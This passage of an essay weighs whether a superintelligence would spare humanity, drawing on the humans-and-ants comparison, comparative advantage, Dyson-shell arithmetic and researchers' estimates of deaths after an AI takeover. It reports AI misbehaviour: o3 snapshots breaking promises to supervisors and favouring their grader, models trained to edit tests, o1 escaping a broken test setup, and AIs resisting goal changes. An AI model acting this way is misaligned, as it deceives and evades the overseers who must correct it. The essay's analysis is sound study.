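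Humans might fail the second condition even though most of them keep their contracts, because a small minority could ruin the deal. One commenter guessed that if an AI ordered people off their land, between 0.1 and 20 per cent of them would try to sabotage it instead of keeping the bargain. Suppose the cafeteria saves $30 a day by using ants, but on one day in a hundred a resentful ant chews through wiring that costs $4,000 to repair. The expected damage is $40 a day, so the owner goes back to a human cleaner. Unlike ants, humans have police and courts that can restrain saboteurs, so they might still be acceptable partners.

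The commenter who drew up the list considered the fourth condition the most important, and expected that humans and a superintelligence would not meet it. The commenter's example was a version of the film *The Matrix* in which machines pay people to generate electricity on bicycles. People could understand this offer and many would accept it, but pedalling is an inefficient way to make electricity. Someone who pedals at 75 watts for eight hours produces 0.6 kilowatt-hours, but eats food containing more than 4 kilowatt-hours of energy that day. The machines would get more electricity by burning the food in a power station.

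Grace does not really dispute this, since she expects AI to eventually do everything people can do. She and the commenter disagree mainly about timing, and she thinks people may still have useful work after AI has become very powerful.

### Two countries that make hot dogs

Comparative advantage seems to get around the fourth condition, because it does not require the weaker party to be better at anything. Yudkowsky explains the idea in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, though he thinks it will not save humanity. In his example, two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

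| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours alone | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. When they trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, which leaves each country with the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted. Trading saves Freedonia one hour of work and Sylvania five.

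The trade works because the countries give up different amounts of one food to make the other. Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up 1.5. Both are therefore better off trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, and in the example they agree on 2. If both countries gave up the same number of buns for a hot dog, neither would gain from trading, however much faster Freedonia was.

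By the same reasoning, an AI that is a million times better than people at physics but only a thousand times better at gardening could gain by leaving the gardening to people and spending that time on physics.

But people can be better off with trade and still not have enough to live on. Suppose the Sylvanians need all 30 hot dogs and 30 buns to survive the week, and can work at most 40 hours. Alone they make 24 of each. With trade at the same price they get nearly 27 of each, so the theorem holds, but they still starve.

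Yudkowsky makes this point in the MIRI essay, saying that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour goes on existing. Nobody in the hot dog example has to eat, and nobody can take over Sylvania. His historical example is the European arrival in the Americas. Both sides could have gained from peaceful trade, but Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than Native American land.

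A commenter on Grace's essay applied the same test to AI. The commenter argued that, besides asking whether AI does everything better than people, we must ask whether it could use people's matter and energy to build something more useful to it than humanity.

A rough calculation shows how people could fail that test. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Crops turn perhaps 1 per cent of the sunlight on a field into food, so one person needs a field that receives about 240 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a day. Solar panels that convert 20 per cent of the light would produce 48 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day on the same field. If a machine could do the person's work on 10 watts, the field would power 200 such machines. The 10-watt figure is invented, and the panels and machines would take resources to build, but the field would still power 20 machines if each used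 100 watts.

Sylvania's one protection in the example is that it can refuse to trade and spend 50 hours making its own food, so trade cannot leave it worse off than it would be alone. People could likewise turn down low wages from an AI and go on working for one another, as long as they kept enough land, energy and raw material to do so. Comparative advantage does not guarantee that they would keep these resources. That would depend on whether the AI respected human property, or whether anyone could force it to.

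### What happened to the horses

Yudkowsky uses horses as an example of workers whose pay fell below the cost of keeping them alive. The United States had roughly 25 million horses and mules around 1920, most of them working, and about 3 million by 1960. Their numbers fell because tractors and lorries had become cheap, even though horses were as strong as before.

Suppose a horse ploughs an acre and a half a day and costs $2 a day to keep. If hiring a tractor costs $4 an acre, the horse's daily work is worth up to $6, so the farmer keeps the horse. If the price of a tractor falls to $1 an acre, the same work is worth at most $1.50. The farmer would still employ a horse that could live on $1.50 a day, but no horse can, so he sells his for slaughter or doesn't replace it when it dies.

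Tractors were better than horses at ploughing both when tractors were scarce and after they became cheap. While tractors were scarce, horses were still worth keeping, because a tractor in one field was unavailable for another. Farmers stopped using horses when factories could make tractors for less than the value of the hay the horses ate.

People differ from horses in ways that could help them. They can learn new jobs, which is why most farm workers who lost their jobs to tractors found other work. Unlike horses, many people also own land, houses or shares, and someone who owns a field can live off the rent after wages have collapsed. If AI made land more valuable, owners would become richer, while people who owned nothing would find food harder to afford.

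### How long people might stay useful

The economist Pascual Restrepo gives probably the best recent defence of human usefulness in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which models an economy where computers can do every kind of valuable work. People's work still has value in this economy because it frees computing power for other uses, and wages settle at the value of the computing power saved. Some jobs that growth doesn't depend on may stay with people, because computers are more valuable elsewhere. But labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero, because computing power grows faster than human labour.

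This is a serious answer to anyone who thinks that people must become useless as soon as AI is better at everything. But in the model, as with the horse, people can live on their wages only if the computing power their work saves is worth more than their food. That becomes less likely if data centres and farms compete for the same land and energy. The model also describes a market economy in which people keep their property, and a superintelligence with its own goals might not maintain one.

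A shorter-term defence of Grace's case is that AI's abilities are uneven. Epoch's tests of office work suggest that people are still needed for a good deal of it. One commenter on Grace's essay imagined an AI that could defeat humanity through one outstanding skill before it could cheaply replace most human work. Such an AI would resemble the lopsided AI that Conitzer considers realistic, and it would need people to run mines and power stations until it could do so itself. A sceptic in another discussion of the essay doubted this stage would ever exist, and expected that any AI strong enough to take control would gain by phasing people out.

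Even if the stage exists, it could be short. Suppose a person's work is worth $200 a day, food costs $5 a day, and the cost of doing the same work by machine halves every year. The wage would fall below the cost of food in the sixth year. The stage would last longer if progress slowed or robots proved hard to build in large numbers. Grace's argument gives people a reason to expect some trade during that stage, but doesn't show what would happen afterward.

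A machine can never replace people in making things that are valuable only because a human made them. Another commenter suggested that an AI trained on human writing might develop a taste for such things and pay for a hand-woven shawl or a live performance. It might also enjoy watching people go about their lives, as visitors watch animals at a zoo. An AI that enjoyed this would keep people around even if they had nothing to sell.

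## Sunlight for Earth and the cost of leaving humans alone

Builders and ants compete for one patch of ground, but an AI would have a whole solar system to build in. Kornetzke made this point against the dam example. Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, also often claim that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. In terms of the inequality, they think an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing humanity.

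A related objection is that machines may not need the same resources as people. Ants live on organic matter, while people run their economies on oil, gas, uranium and sunlight. Rooftop solar panels take nothing that ants eat, so perhaps a far more intelligent machine would run on something people have no use for. In one online debate, a sceptic of this idea tried to list what such a machine would need and wrote only question marks. The sceptic could imagine it tapping the heat inside the Earth or building a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure around the Sun that captures nearly all its light, but thought anything beyond that sounded like magic.

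Having different needs from an AI would not be enough to protect people. Ants have no use for coal, but an open-cast mine destroys every nest above the seam. People also did more damage to other species as they moved from chopping wood to drilling for oil. A machine that depended on a resource unknown to science would spare humanity only if it could obtain that resource without ruining the air, the water or the climate.

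### What AI runs on today

At present AI needs electricity, land and water on Earth, as people do. The International Energy Agency's April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the electricity consumption of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects 950 in 2030. That is a rise from 1.5 per cent of world demand, according to the IEA's *Artificial intelligence*, to about 3 per cent. Data centres also do work unrelated to AI, but the ones built for AI are growing fastest, and their consumption rose by half in 2025.

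Zawya reports that researchers at the United Nations University expect the land footprint of data centres to grow from 6,900 square kilometres in 2025 to more than 14,500 in 2030, which is about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's land. They expect the centres to consume 9.3 trillion litres of water a year by then. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026) compares that water to the basic domestic needs of all 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa. A data centre may compete with a nearby town for water, but at this scale nobody has to choose between data centres and humanity.

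Data centres' 485 terawatt-hours a year averages 55 gigawatts. The Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly three million times as much. The large-universe objection is therefore about a future AI with far more industry than anyone has now. Today's data centres suggest only that this industry would begin on Earth, with the same resources people use.

### Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky's 2024 reply to the accelerationists begins with the price of the Earth's sunlight. Imagine a sphere centred on the Sun and passing through the Earth. All the Sun's light crosses this sphere, whose area is 4π*D*², where *D* is the distance from the Sun to the Earth. The Earth blocks a disc of area π*R*², where *R* is its radius. The Earth's share of the light is therefore

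π*R*² / 4π*D*² = (*R* / 2*D*)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m / 3 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that built a Dyson shell and left a hole for the Earth would give up that share of its energy income.

Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote, and the same share of that is about $77. He would not miss the money, but he won't send it to a stranger who asks. MIRI's essay then uses the arithmetic of comparative advantage to show that people could not count on buying the sunlight either.

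Yudkowsky's Arnault example refutes, as he intended, the inference from "the solar system is large" to "an AI that does not care about people will leave them alone". Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive biscuit, but so could someone with a few hundred dollars in the bank, and either would do so because they wanted the biscuit. Even if Arnault gave $77 to causes at random until he had nothing left, he could make only about 2.2 billion gifts, far fewer than the number of things he could do with $77.

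The dam company behaves the same way. Sparing a nest at height 9.99 would cost it only 0.00005 units of profit, but if it gives the ants no weight, it still raises the water to 10.

The example is not about whether an AI would want to spare the Earth, and Arnault's refusal is weak evidence on that question. Giving $77 to everyone alive would cost him more than $600 billion, so he has to turn most strangers away. An AI would face only one such request, from humanity, though a critic of this point answered that older AI models and other species might ask too. Several readers also pointed out that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, and Yudkowsky does not deny that Arnault has done good.

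One reader proposed a closer comparison. Suppose you own a business that earns $77 a year. Arnault seizes it and grows it into his entire fortune, and you ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. Many billionaires would probably agree. People would likewise be asking to keep light they already have. But the comparison relies on a sense of fairness, which an AI that did not care about people at all might not have.

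The equivalent sum could be higher or lower than $77, depending on what people ask for. Yudkowsky notes that 800 gigawatts would keep every human body running. Growing the food for that takes about 80 terawatts of sunlight, because crops store about 1 per cent of the sunlight's energy. That is 2 parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output, equivalent to 4 cents of Arnault's money.

To keep the Earth as it is, the AI would have to direct the shell's waste heat away from the Earth as well as leave a hole for sunlight. The shell has to get rid of the energy it uses, and it would do so as infrared radiation. If it radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much infrared as it now receives sunlight, on top of the sunlight coming through the hole. Doubling the Earth's energy supply would raise its average temperature from 15°C to about 70°C.

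### Would an AI want all the sunlight?

An AI would have to decide whether to leave a hole for Earth's sunlight only if it wanted the rest of the shell around the Sun. Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason to expect such an AI. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can cure cancer, and he doubts that an easygoing one could.

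His example of the opposite is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In a security test, o1 had to break into software and retrieve hidden text, but the software had failed to start. The model searched the network, found an opening the testers had left by mistake, and started a new copy of the software with a command to print the text.

This shows great persistence, but o1 stopped once it had the text. A company can fight hard to raise its reservoir to height 10 and still have no reason to go to 11. Programmers who trained an AI to play the board game Hex found that it dawdled in games it was sure to win, because they had rewarded it for winning regardless of speed.

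Yudkowsky's better argument concerns an AI with many goals. If training leaves it with a hundred different wants, at least one will probably be open-ended, so that a little more energy always satisfies it a little better. That want alone gives the AI a reason to build the shell, even if the other ninety-nine are modest. He adds that a lazy AI might build a tireless one to do its work. This makes unlimited appetite plausible, although the argument relies on guesses about what training produces. Those guesses also support his opponents, because a hundred accidental wants might include a slight wish to keep people alive.

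### What complete indifference leads to

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares 2023), written partly in response to Grace's essay on trading with ants, considers an AI that gives no weight to humans or other living things. Soares thinks such an AI would kill everyone, because living things contain energy and matter that it could use for something else. He expects that the Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun. (With waste heat from the shell, the Earth might stay warm but go dark, which would still end farming.) He also mentions that people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival.

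One objection is that the Earth holds very little energy compared with the Sun. Soares replies that the AI doesn't have to choose between them, and that it will also collect the energy in plants and animals if it gets out more energy than it puts in.

He recalls that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, but warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years. The figure is roughly right for land. Land plants contain some 450 billion tonnes of carbon, or 3 kilograms per square metre of land. This amounts to about 6 kilograms of dry plant matter, which releases around 110 megajoules when burned. A square metre receives about 17 megajoules of sunlight a day, so burning the plants on it yields as much energy as six or seven days of sunlight. But an AI can burn them only once, and the Sun takes only about a twentieth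 of a millisecond to give off as much energy as all life on Earth contains.

Soares also says that cows are still alive because people cannot yet take one apart and reassemble the pieces into something more useful. Once people can grow meat cheaply in factories, he expects the number of cows to fall as the number of horses did. The remaining horses are there because people enjoy having them, and Soares agrees that an AI would not kill humans it enjoyed having around. He thinks nobody knows how to build such an AI, and that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

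### A billionth or a trillionth

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied below the post that Soares should have talked about quantities. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He considered the energy from burning the living world negligible. He thought keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI's expansion, but probably by about a month rather than a year.

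During such a delay, the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Anything leaving the Earth now could eventually reach places up to about 16 billion light years away. That boundary moves inwards by about one light year a year, so the reachable distance shrinks by about one part in 16 billion each year. The reachable volume shrinks three times as fast in proportion, so a year's delay puts about 2 parts in ten billion of everything within reach out of reach. A month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion, which falls within Christiano's range.

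| What the AI gives up | Share lost | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 in ten billion of the Sun's output | $77 |
| Sunlight to grow everyone's food | 2 in ten trillion of the Sun's output | 4 cents |
| A year of expansion into space | 2 in ten billion of the reachable universe | $32 |
| A month of expansion into space | 1 in 60 billion of the reachable universe | Under $3 |

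Christiano argues that because sparing humans would take so few resources, even a very slight preference about them will outweigh what an AI would gain by killing them. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on honouring gods that most other people don't believe in. He thinks the crux is whether an AI would care a tiny amount, and complains that Soares's post doesn't address it.

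Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50 per cent, but he thinks complete indifference is one of the less likely reasons. A weak AI might kill many people to win, or carry out threats to make others back down. An AI might have goals that happen to be fatal to people, such as turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or it might dislike humans. He thinks the most likely cause is a conflict between powerful AIs.

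An AI in conflict with another AI can give up much more by sparing humans. Suppose two AIs start with equal industry and each doubles its number of factories every week. If one pauses for four weeks to protect people, it ends up with a sixteenth of its rival's industry and may lose everything. If both agreed to pause together, they would give up almost nothing.

Soares answered that he had only meant to explain why an AI would kill people if it were utterly indifferent to them. He agreed that this shows everyone will die only if the AI won't care about them, and he added a clarification to the top of the post. He also expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, which would prevent long fights over resources.

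Carl Shulman, who agreed with nearly everything in Christiano's comment, was not satisfied. He thought it mattered a great deal whether "we will almost certainly be killed" is true, because most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the distant galaxies. Similarly, he thought climate activists should not say that missing the next emissions target will kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone.

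Soares was entitled to answer a narrow question, and his answer is sound for an AI that has the power to act and an open-ended use for resources. But people who hear the ant comparison don't take it as a claim about an AI whose care for people is exactly zero rather than a trillionth. Someone who uses the comparison to predict human extinction needs the part of the argument that Soares left out.

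### Heat

Christiano considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth more important and more plausible than the Dyson shell. An AI could cause such damage long before it could enclose a star.

Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. If machines on Earth gave off heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight the planet absorbs, they would warm it about as strongly as all the greenhouse gases people have added so far. Boiling the oceans would take more. The surface would have to go from an average of 288 kelvin to 373, and because a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, the Earth would have to shed 2.8 times as much heat as it does now. The machines would therefore have to give off about 1.8 times as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. (The real figure would be lower, since hot air holds more water vapour and traps more heat.)

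The sunlight that reaches Earth is an enormous amount of energy by human standards, but less than a billionth of what the Sun gives off. An AI that did its work on Earth could make the planet unlivable while leaving almost all the energy in the solar system untouched. The size of the solar system helps people only if the AI moves its industry off Earth before that happens.

The electricity used by data centres grew by 17 per cent in 2025. If it somehow kept growing at that rate, in about 95 years it would equal the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that started from the same level and doubled its energy use every year would take about 22 years, and would reach 1 per cent of that power 6 or 7 years earlier. Governments would presumably try to stop it well before then, so this disaster scenario assumes that they no longer could.

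An AI that cared slightly about people might not care about their planet. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt points out that it could boil the oceans and keep people alive in shelters. He thinks that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs might take only a trillionth, but he counts that as death for anyone who would object to it.

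### How much care is enough

When an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people, and has no other reason to keep or remove them, its choice depends on whether its care for them is above or below zero. A company that values the ants at one ten-thousandth of a unit will spare the nest at height 9.99. One that dislikes them to the same degree will raise the water to 10.01 to drown a nest that an indifferent company would have left dry. Hawking and Musk used the comparison to take motives out of the discussion, but if Christiano is right about how little the AI would give up, very faint motives determine whether people are spared. Wei Dai asked why an AI with a trace of kindness shouldn't also have a trace of pleasure in its enemies' suffering.

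It also matters how much an AI cares about people relative to the resources it could use. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of value for every person it kills and gains 1,000 for every star it uses. To save 8 billion people, it would give up as many as 8 million stars, far more than the one they need. But if the AI could reach 10 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars in each, it would lose about 190 billion stars for every year it delayed, so it would hold back for people's sake for only about 20 minutes.

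An AI that set aside a billionth of its wealth for keeping people alive could wait about five years, plenty of time to move people to safety or to build its factories elsewhere. With a trillionth, it could wait about two days, and Christiano's figure of a month lies between the two.

By "slight caring" Greenblatt means the fixed share, which he finds natural because people often behave that way. Even someone who normally decides by adding up harms and benefits probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. A critic replied that an AI might care about people as a shopper cares about a second-best fruit. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Both descriptions fit some human behaviour, and nobody knows which would fit a superintelligence, so "the AI will care about us a little"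 is too vague to be reassuring, even if it is true.

### Slightly kind, but to whom?

In a separate exchange with Soares that same year, Christiano argued that people would devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. Because humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, he found it strange to be confident that AI would be a million times less kind. This argument does not address how an AI might come to care. One example is weak evidence, but he was only arguing against near-certainty.

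Soares doubts that people have this kind of care. He might spend $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but he would rather spend it on helping them grow into creatures that understand friendship, if he could. He expects people who protect nature to change it too, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI with a faint interest in people might likewise replace them with something it liked better. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he would not count an improved copy of humanity as survival.

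Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, suspects that after enough reflection he would no longer give special consideration to creatures just because they are already alive. An AI might reach the same view and give its kindness to minds it could create.

Christiano answered that ordinary helpers pay attention to the creatures they are helping, and that a decent person tries something else if those creatures strongly dislike the help. He thought only an unusual kind of altruist would go ahead with help that the recipients considered as bad as murder.

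His answer is stronger for humans than it would be for ants. An AI could ask people whether they wanted to be replaced, and most would say no, whereas Conitzer's anteater farmers could not ask the ants whether they approved of the farms. Soares's worry is more serious when people agree to a series of small changes whose end result they would have refused at the start. The exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people and warp them instead of killing them. But he said only that the argument plausibly supported a chance of "at least 1 in 1000", and he was not sure what he would eventually conclude.

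### The chances of surviving a takeover

In 2023, Christiano published rough guesses that put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11 per cent, which matches his even odds of mass death if a takeover happens. He put the chance that most humans die for other reasons around the time powerful AI arrives, such as a more destructive war, at another 9 per cent. He advised readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 the next.

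In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt assumes that AIs have seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He guesses that about half of all people would then die, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction.

| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| An AI that wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of very many deaths |
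| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, if growth has not already killed everyone |

The estimate for industrial growth depends mostly on whether an AI would have even a slight reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks it 85 per cent likely that it would, either because it cared slightly about them or because someone else would reward it for saving them. He gives a 20 per cent chance that this reason wouldn't be enough. The AI might be too impatient to wait even a month, might be in a race with other AIs, or might never get round to saving people, as human organisations seldom get round to the aims that need the fewest resources and matter least to them. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that the AI has a slight reason to keep people alive and that this reason is enough.

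A commenter who accepted the structure of this argument put the chance of such a reason at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Changing that estimate from 85 per cent to 15, and leaving the others the same, lowers the chance that slight care saves people from about 70 per cent to 12. None of these people has data from which to calculate the chance of such a reason, so their estimates differ according to how they imagine a mind that doesn't exist yet.

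Another critic expects an AI takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone, and compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill half the passengers. The critic argues that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. The critic's estimates imply that about 89 per cent of people would die in a takeover.

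The resistance argument is a problem for Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from industrial growth, in which people mostly die as bystanders. But Greenblatt can reply that resistance poses little threat to an AI with effectively all power, and Shulman calculated that even several superintelligent guards per person would take far less than a trillionth of its resources. Such an AI could easily let people live, though one that had only just taken power might not yet have the resources for the guards.

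## If the ants had trained the builders

People design and train AI, whereas ants had no part in making humans. Estimates of how much an AI would care about people have to allow for this difference.

In an online discussion of AI risk, someone asked why people, if they are the ants, should expect to be able to restrain a superintelligence. One commenter replied that ants never designed human brains. If they had, they could have made people find ants as lovable as puppies, and made hurting an ant feel like touching a hot stove. People with such brains might still kill ants when they had to, but would mostly leave them alone.

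The questioner thought the gap would be too wide for this to matter, and that if a colony spelled out a plea for mercy in English, people would be amazed for a few weeks and then carry on as before. But a plea has to persuade a mind that already exists, and the commenter's ants had shaped the builders' minds beforehand. People can love a creature without being persuaded to, as they do with puppies.

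The objection changes the care term in the sparing inequality. Hawking's dam company gives the ants no weight, but ants who had built the company could have chosen the weight. If they had set it at 20, the company would spare any nest above a height of about 3.7, since sparing a lower one would cost more than 20 units of profit. If Christiano is right about how few resources sparing humanity would take, a far smaller weight could be enough to protect people.

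AI developers cannot set this number directly. A language model first learns to predict a vast amount of human writing. Developers then have people or software score its answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They can reward the behaviour they would expect from a caring AI, but they do not see whether care produces it.

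Participants in a related debate disagreed about whether training an AI is better or worse than breeding dogs. A breeder starts with an animal whose traits are well known and changes it a little at a time, so the result is still recognisably a dog. An AI trainer has no such starting point but can supply billions of examples of the desired behaviour. This is an advantage, but more examples don't help if a caring AI and an uncaring one would respond to all of them in the same way.

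### Knowing what the makers want

In *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from his book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) divides aligning a superintelligence into getting it to learn human goals, adopt them and retain them. His example of learning goals without adopting them is a politician you dislike, whose goals you know but don't share.

A con artist is a starker example, because he has to understand his victim's hopes to exploit them. Many philosophers hold that reasoning alone never supplies a first goal, though others disagree. If the philosophers who hold this view are right, even an AI that understood human wishes perfectly would need a further reason to fulfil them.

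Tegmark feared that developers would have very little time to give an AI that reason. They would have to do it after the AI became smart enough to understand human goals but before it became powerful enough to stop them from changing its own. Parents have years to influence a child at the comparable stage, but an AI might pass through it in days or hours.

So far the stage has lasted much longer than Tegmark expected. Today's language models understand ordinary human wishes well, and developers can still retrain them or switch them off. This gives people more time to experiment, although the stage could still end suddenly. It also means that getting the models to adopt human goals is a more pressing problem than getting them to understand those goals.

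### Tegmark's ants

Even an AI that adopted human goals might later drop them. Tegmark asks the reader to imagine being a robot that ants have built. The robot shares the ants' goals, helps them build better anthills and keeps improving itself until it has human intelligence. He doubts that the robot would spend the rest of its life on anthills. It might develop interests the ants could never grasp, and find a way to override its urge to protect them.

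The same excerpt repeats Hawking's point about flooding anthills for dams, so Tegmark uses ants for two different warnings. One is about builders who never cared about the ants, and the other is about a robot that cares at first and then stops. Conitzer's comparison leaves out the possibility of such a change, because its humans stay obedient to their ants throughout.

This argument predates the ant comparison. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, compared a machine's makers to human genes. Natural selection gave people desires, such as those for sex and sweet food, that roughly served to pass on their genes in the surroundings where humans evolved, rather than the goal of passing on genes itself. People now understand that genetic goal but find it rather banal, and they follow their own feelings instead, using contraception and drinking diet soda. Tegmark thinks a superintelligence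 might come to regard the protection of humans in the same way.

Omohundro, whose argument about resources Hawking borrowed, gives the standard reason to expect the opposite. On his website, Self-Aware Systems, he describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone gave it the added goal of playing checkers, it would play less chess, which is bad by its current standards. It would therefore resist the change, and for the same reason it would usually not change its own goals. Tegmark finds this plausible up to a point. Few people would accept a brain implant that made them smarter if it also made them want to kill their families.

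Contraception is a much better example of a training process instilling the wrong goal than of a mind abandoning its goal. People never had the goal of spreading their genes. They had the substitutes, and they kept them. This should worry AI developers and make them careful about which goals an AI adopts, but it is little evidence about whether the AI will keep those goals.

Parental love is a problem for Tegmark's argument. Many parents know that evolution made them love their children, and they love them just as much. If the ants had made people adore them, an adult who read how they did it would probably still adore them.

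The robot story also relies on the reader's boredom at the thought of a lifetime of anthills. That boredom comes from a human appetite for novelty, which the ants had no reason to give the robot. A robot that wanted only good anthills would have no competing interest to develop. But real AI models learn from human writing, which is full of people who outgrow what their parents wanted for them, so developers cannot assume that they are building a robot that single-minded.

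Tegmark's stronger example is an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it studies the brain and concludes that souls do not exist. Omohundro's argument doesn't help here, because the AI has not chosen to give up its goal but cannot keep it. It needs a replacement, and its makers never specified one. "Human welfare" might turn out to be less empty than "souls in heaven", but people already disagree about what it includes.

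### Caring about the score

Suppose the ants that built the dam company cannot see its accounts. They release an approving scent when content, and they have trained the company to value that scent at 20 units. They hope this amounts to valuing the ants.

If the company stops the water at the ants' nest, it earns 42 units of profit and 20 for the scent, or 62 in all. It could instead cheat by drowning the ants and making the scent in a factory, which would earn 50 + 20 = 70 units, less the cost of the factory. If the factory costs 12 units, cheating earns 58, so the company spares the nest and looks exactly like a company that loves ants. Once better chemistry cuts the cost to 1 unit, cheating earns 69, and the company floods the valley because it has become more capable, though its values are the same.

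AI researchers call a model a *reward-seeker* if it aims for a high score from its *grader*, the automated process that evaluates its output. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell a reward-seeker from a well-intentioned model by watching what it does.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals, so that each copy came to believe what its documents described. One copy was taught that the grader likes single quotation marks in computer code and that users like double ones. Another was taught the reverse. If the first copy then uses more single quotation marks than the second, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

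Both beliefs are necessary because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it, and change its style for their sake. The documents also described only what each party wanted, not how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please. But the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, a leaning the original model already had.

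The team then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during a training run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against fictional European laws. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

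The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped their preferences.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
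|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after learning that the grader wanted results. Its behaviour changed much more when it learned that the grader wanted honesty. That version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time, and an observer who saw only that version might have concluded that it cared about promises. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

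Training that rewards cheating seems to make this worse. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests, and both learned to do so. On one question of coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. The average shift for Kimi K2.5, a model from another company, rose from 2 points to 15.

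These results count against the hope that training automatically instils care, but they do not show that training can't instil it. The o3 snapshots all come from one run of one model and had received no training meant to make them safe or honest, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers also had to adjust their method considerably before it worked reliably, so if it found nothing in another model, they could not be sure whether there was nothing to find or the method had failed.

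### What models say they would choose

Another way to look for care in an AI is to offer it many pairs of outcomes and see which it prefers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer A or B. The researchers repeated the questions with the options reversed, to cancel out any habit of picking the first.

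They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average value *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* is worth 1 more than *y* and each variance is a half, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

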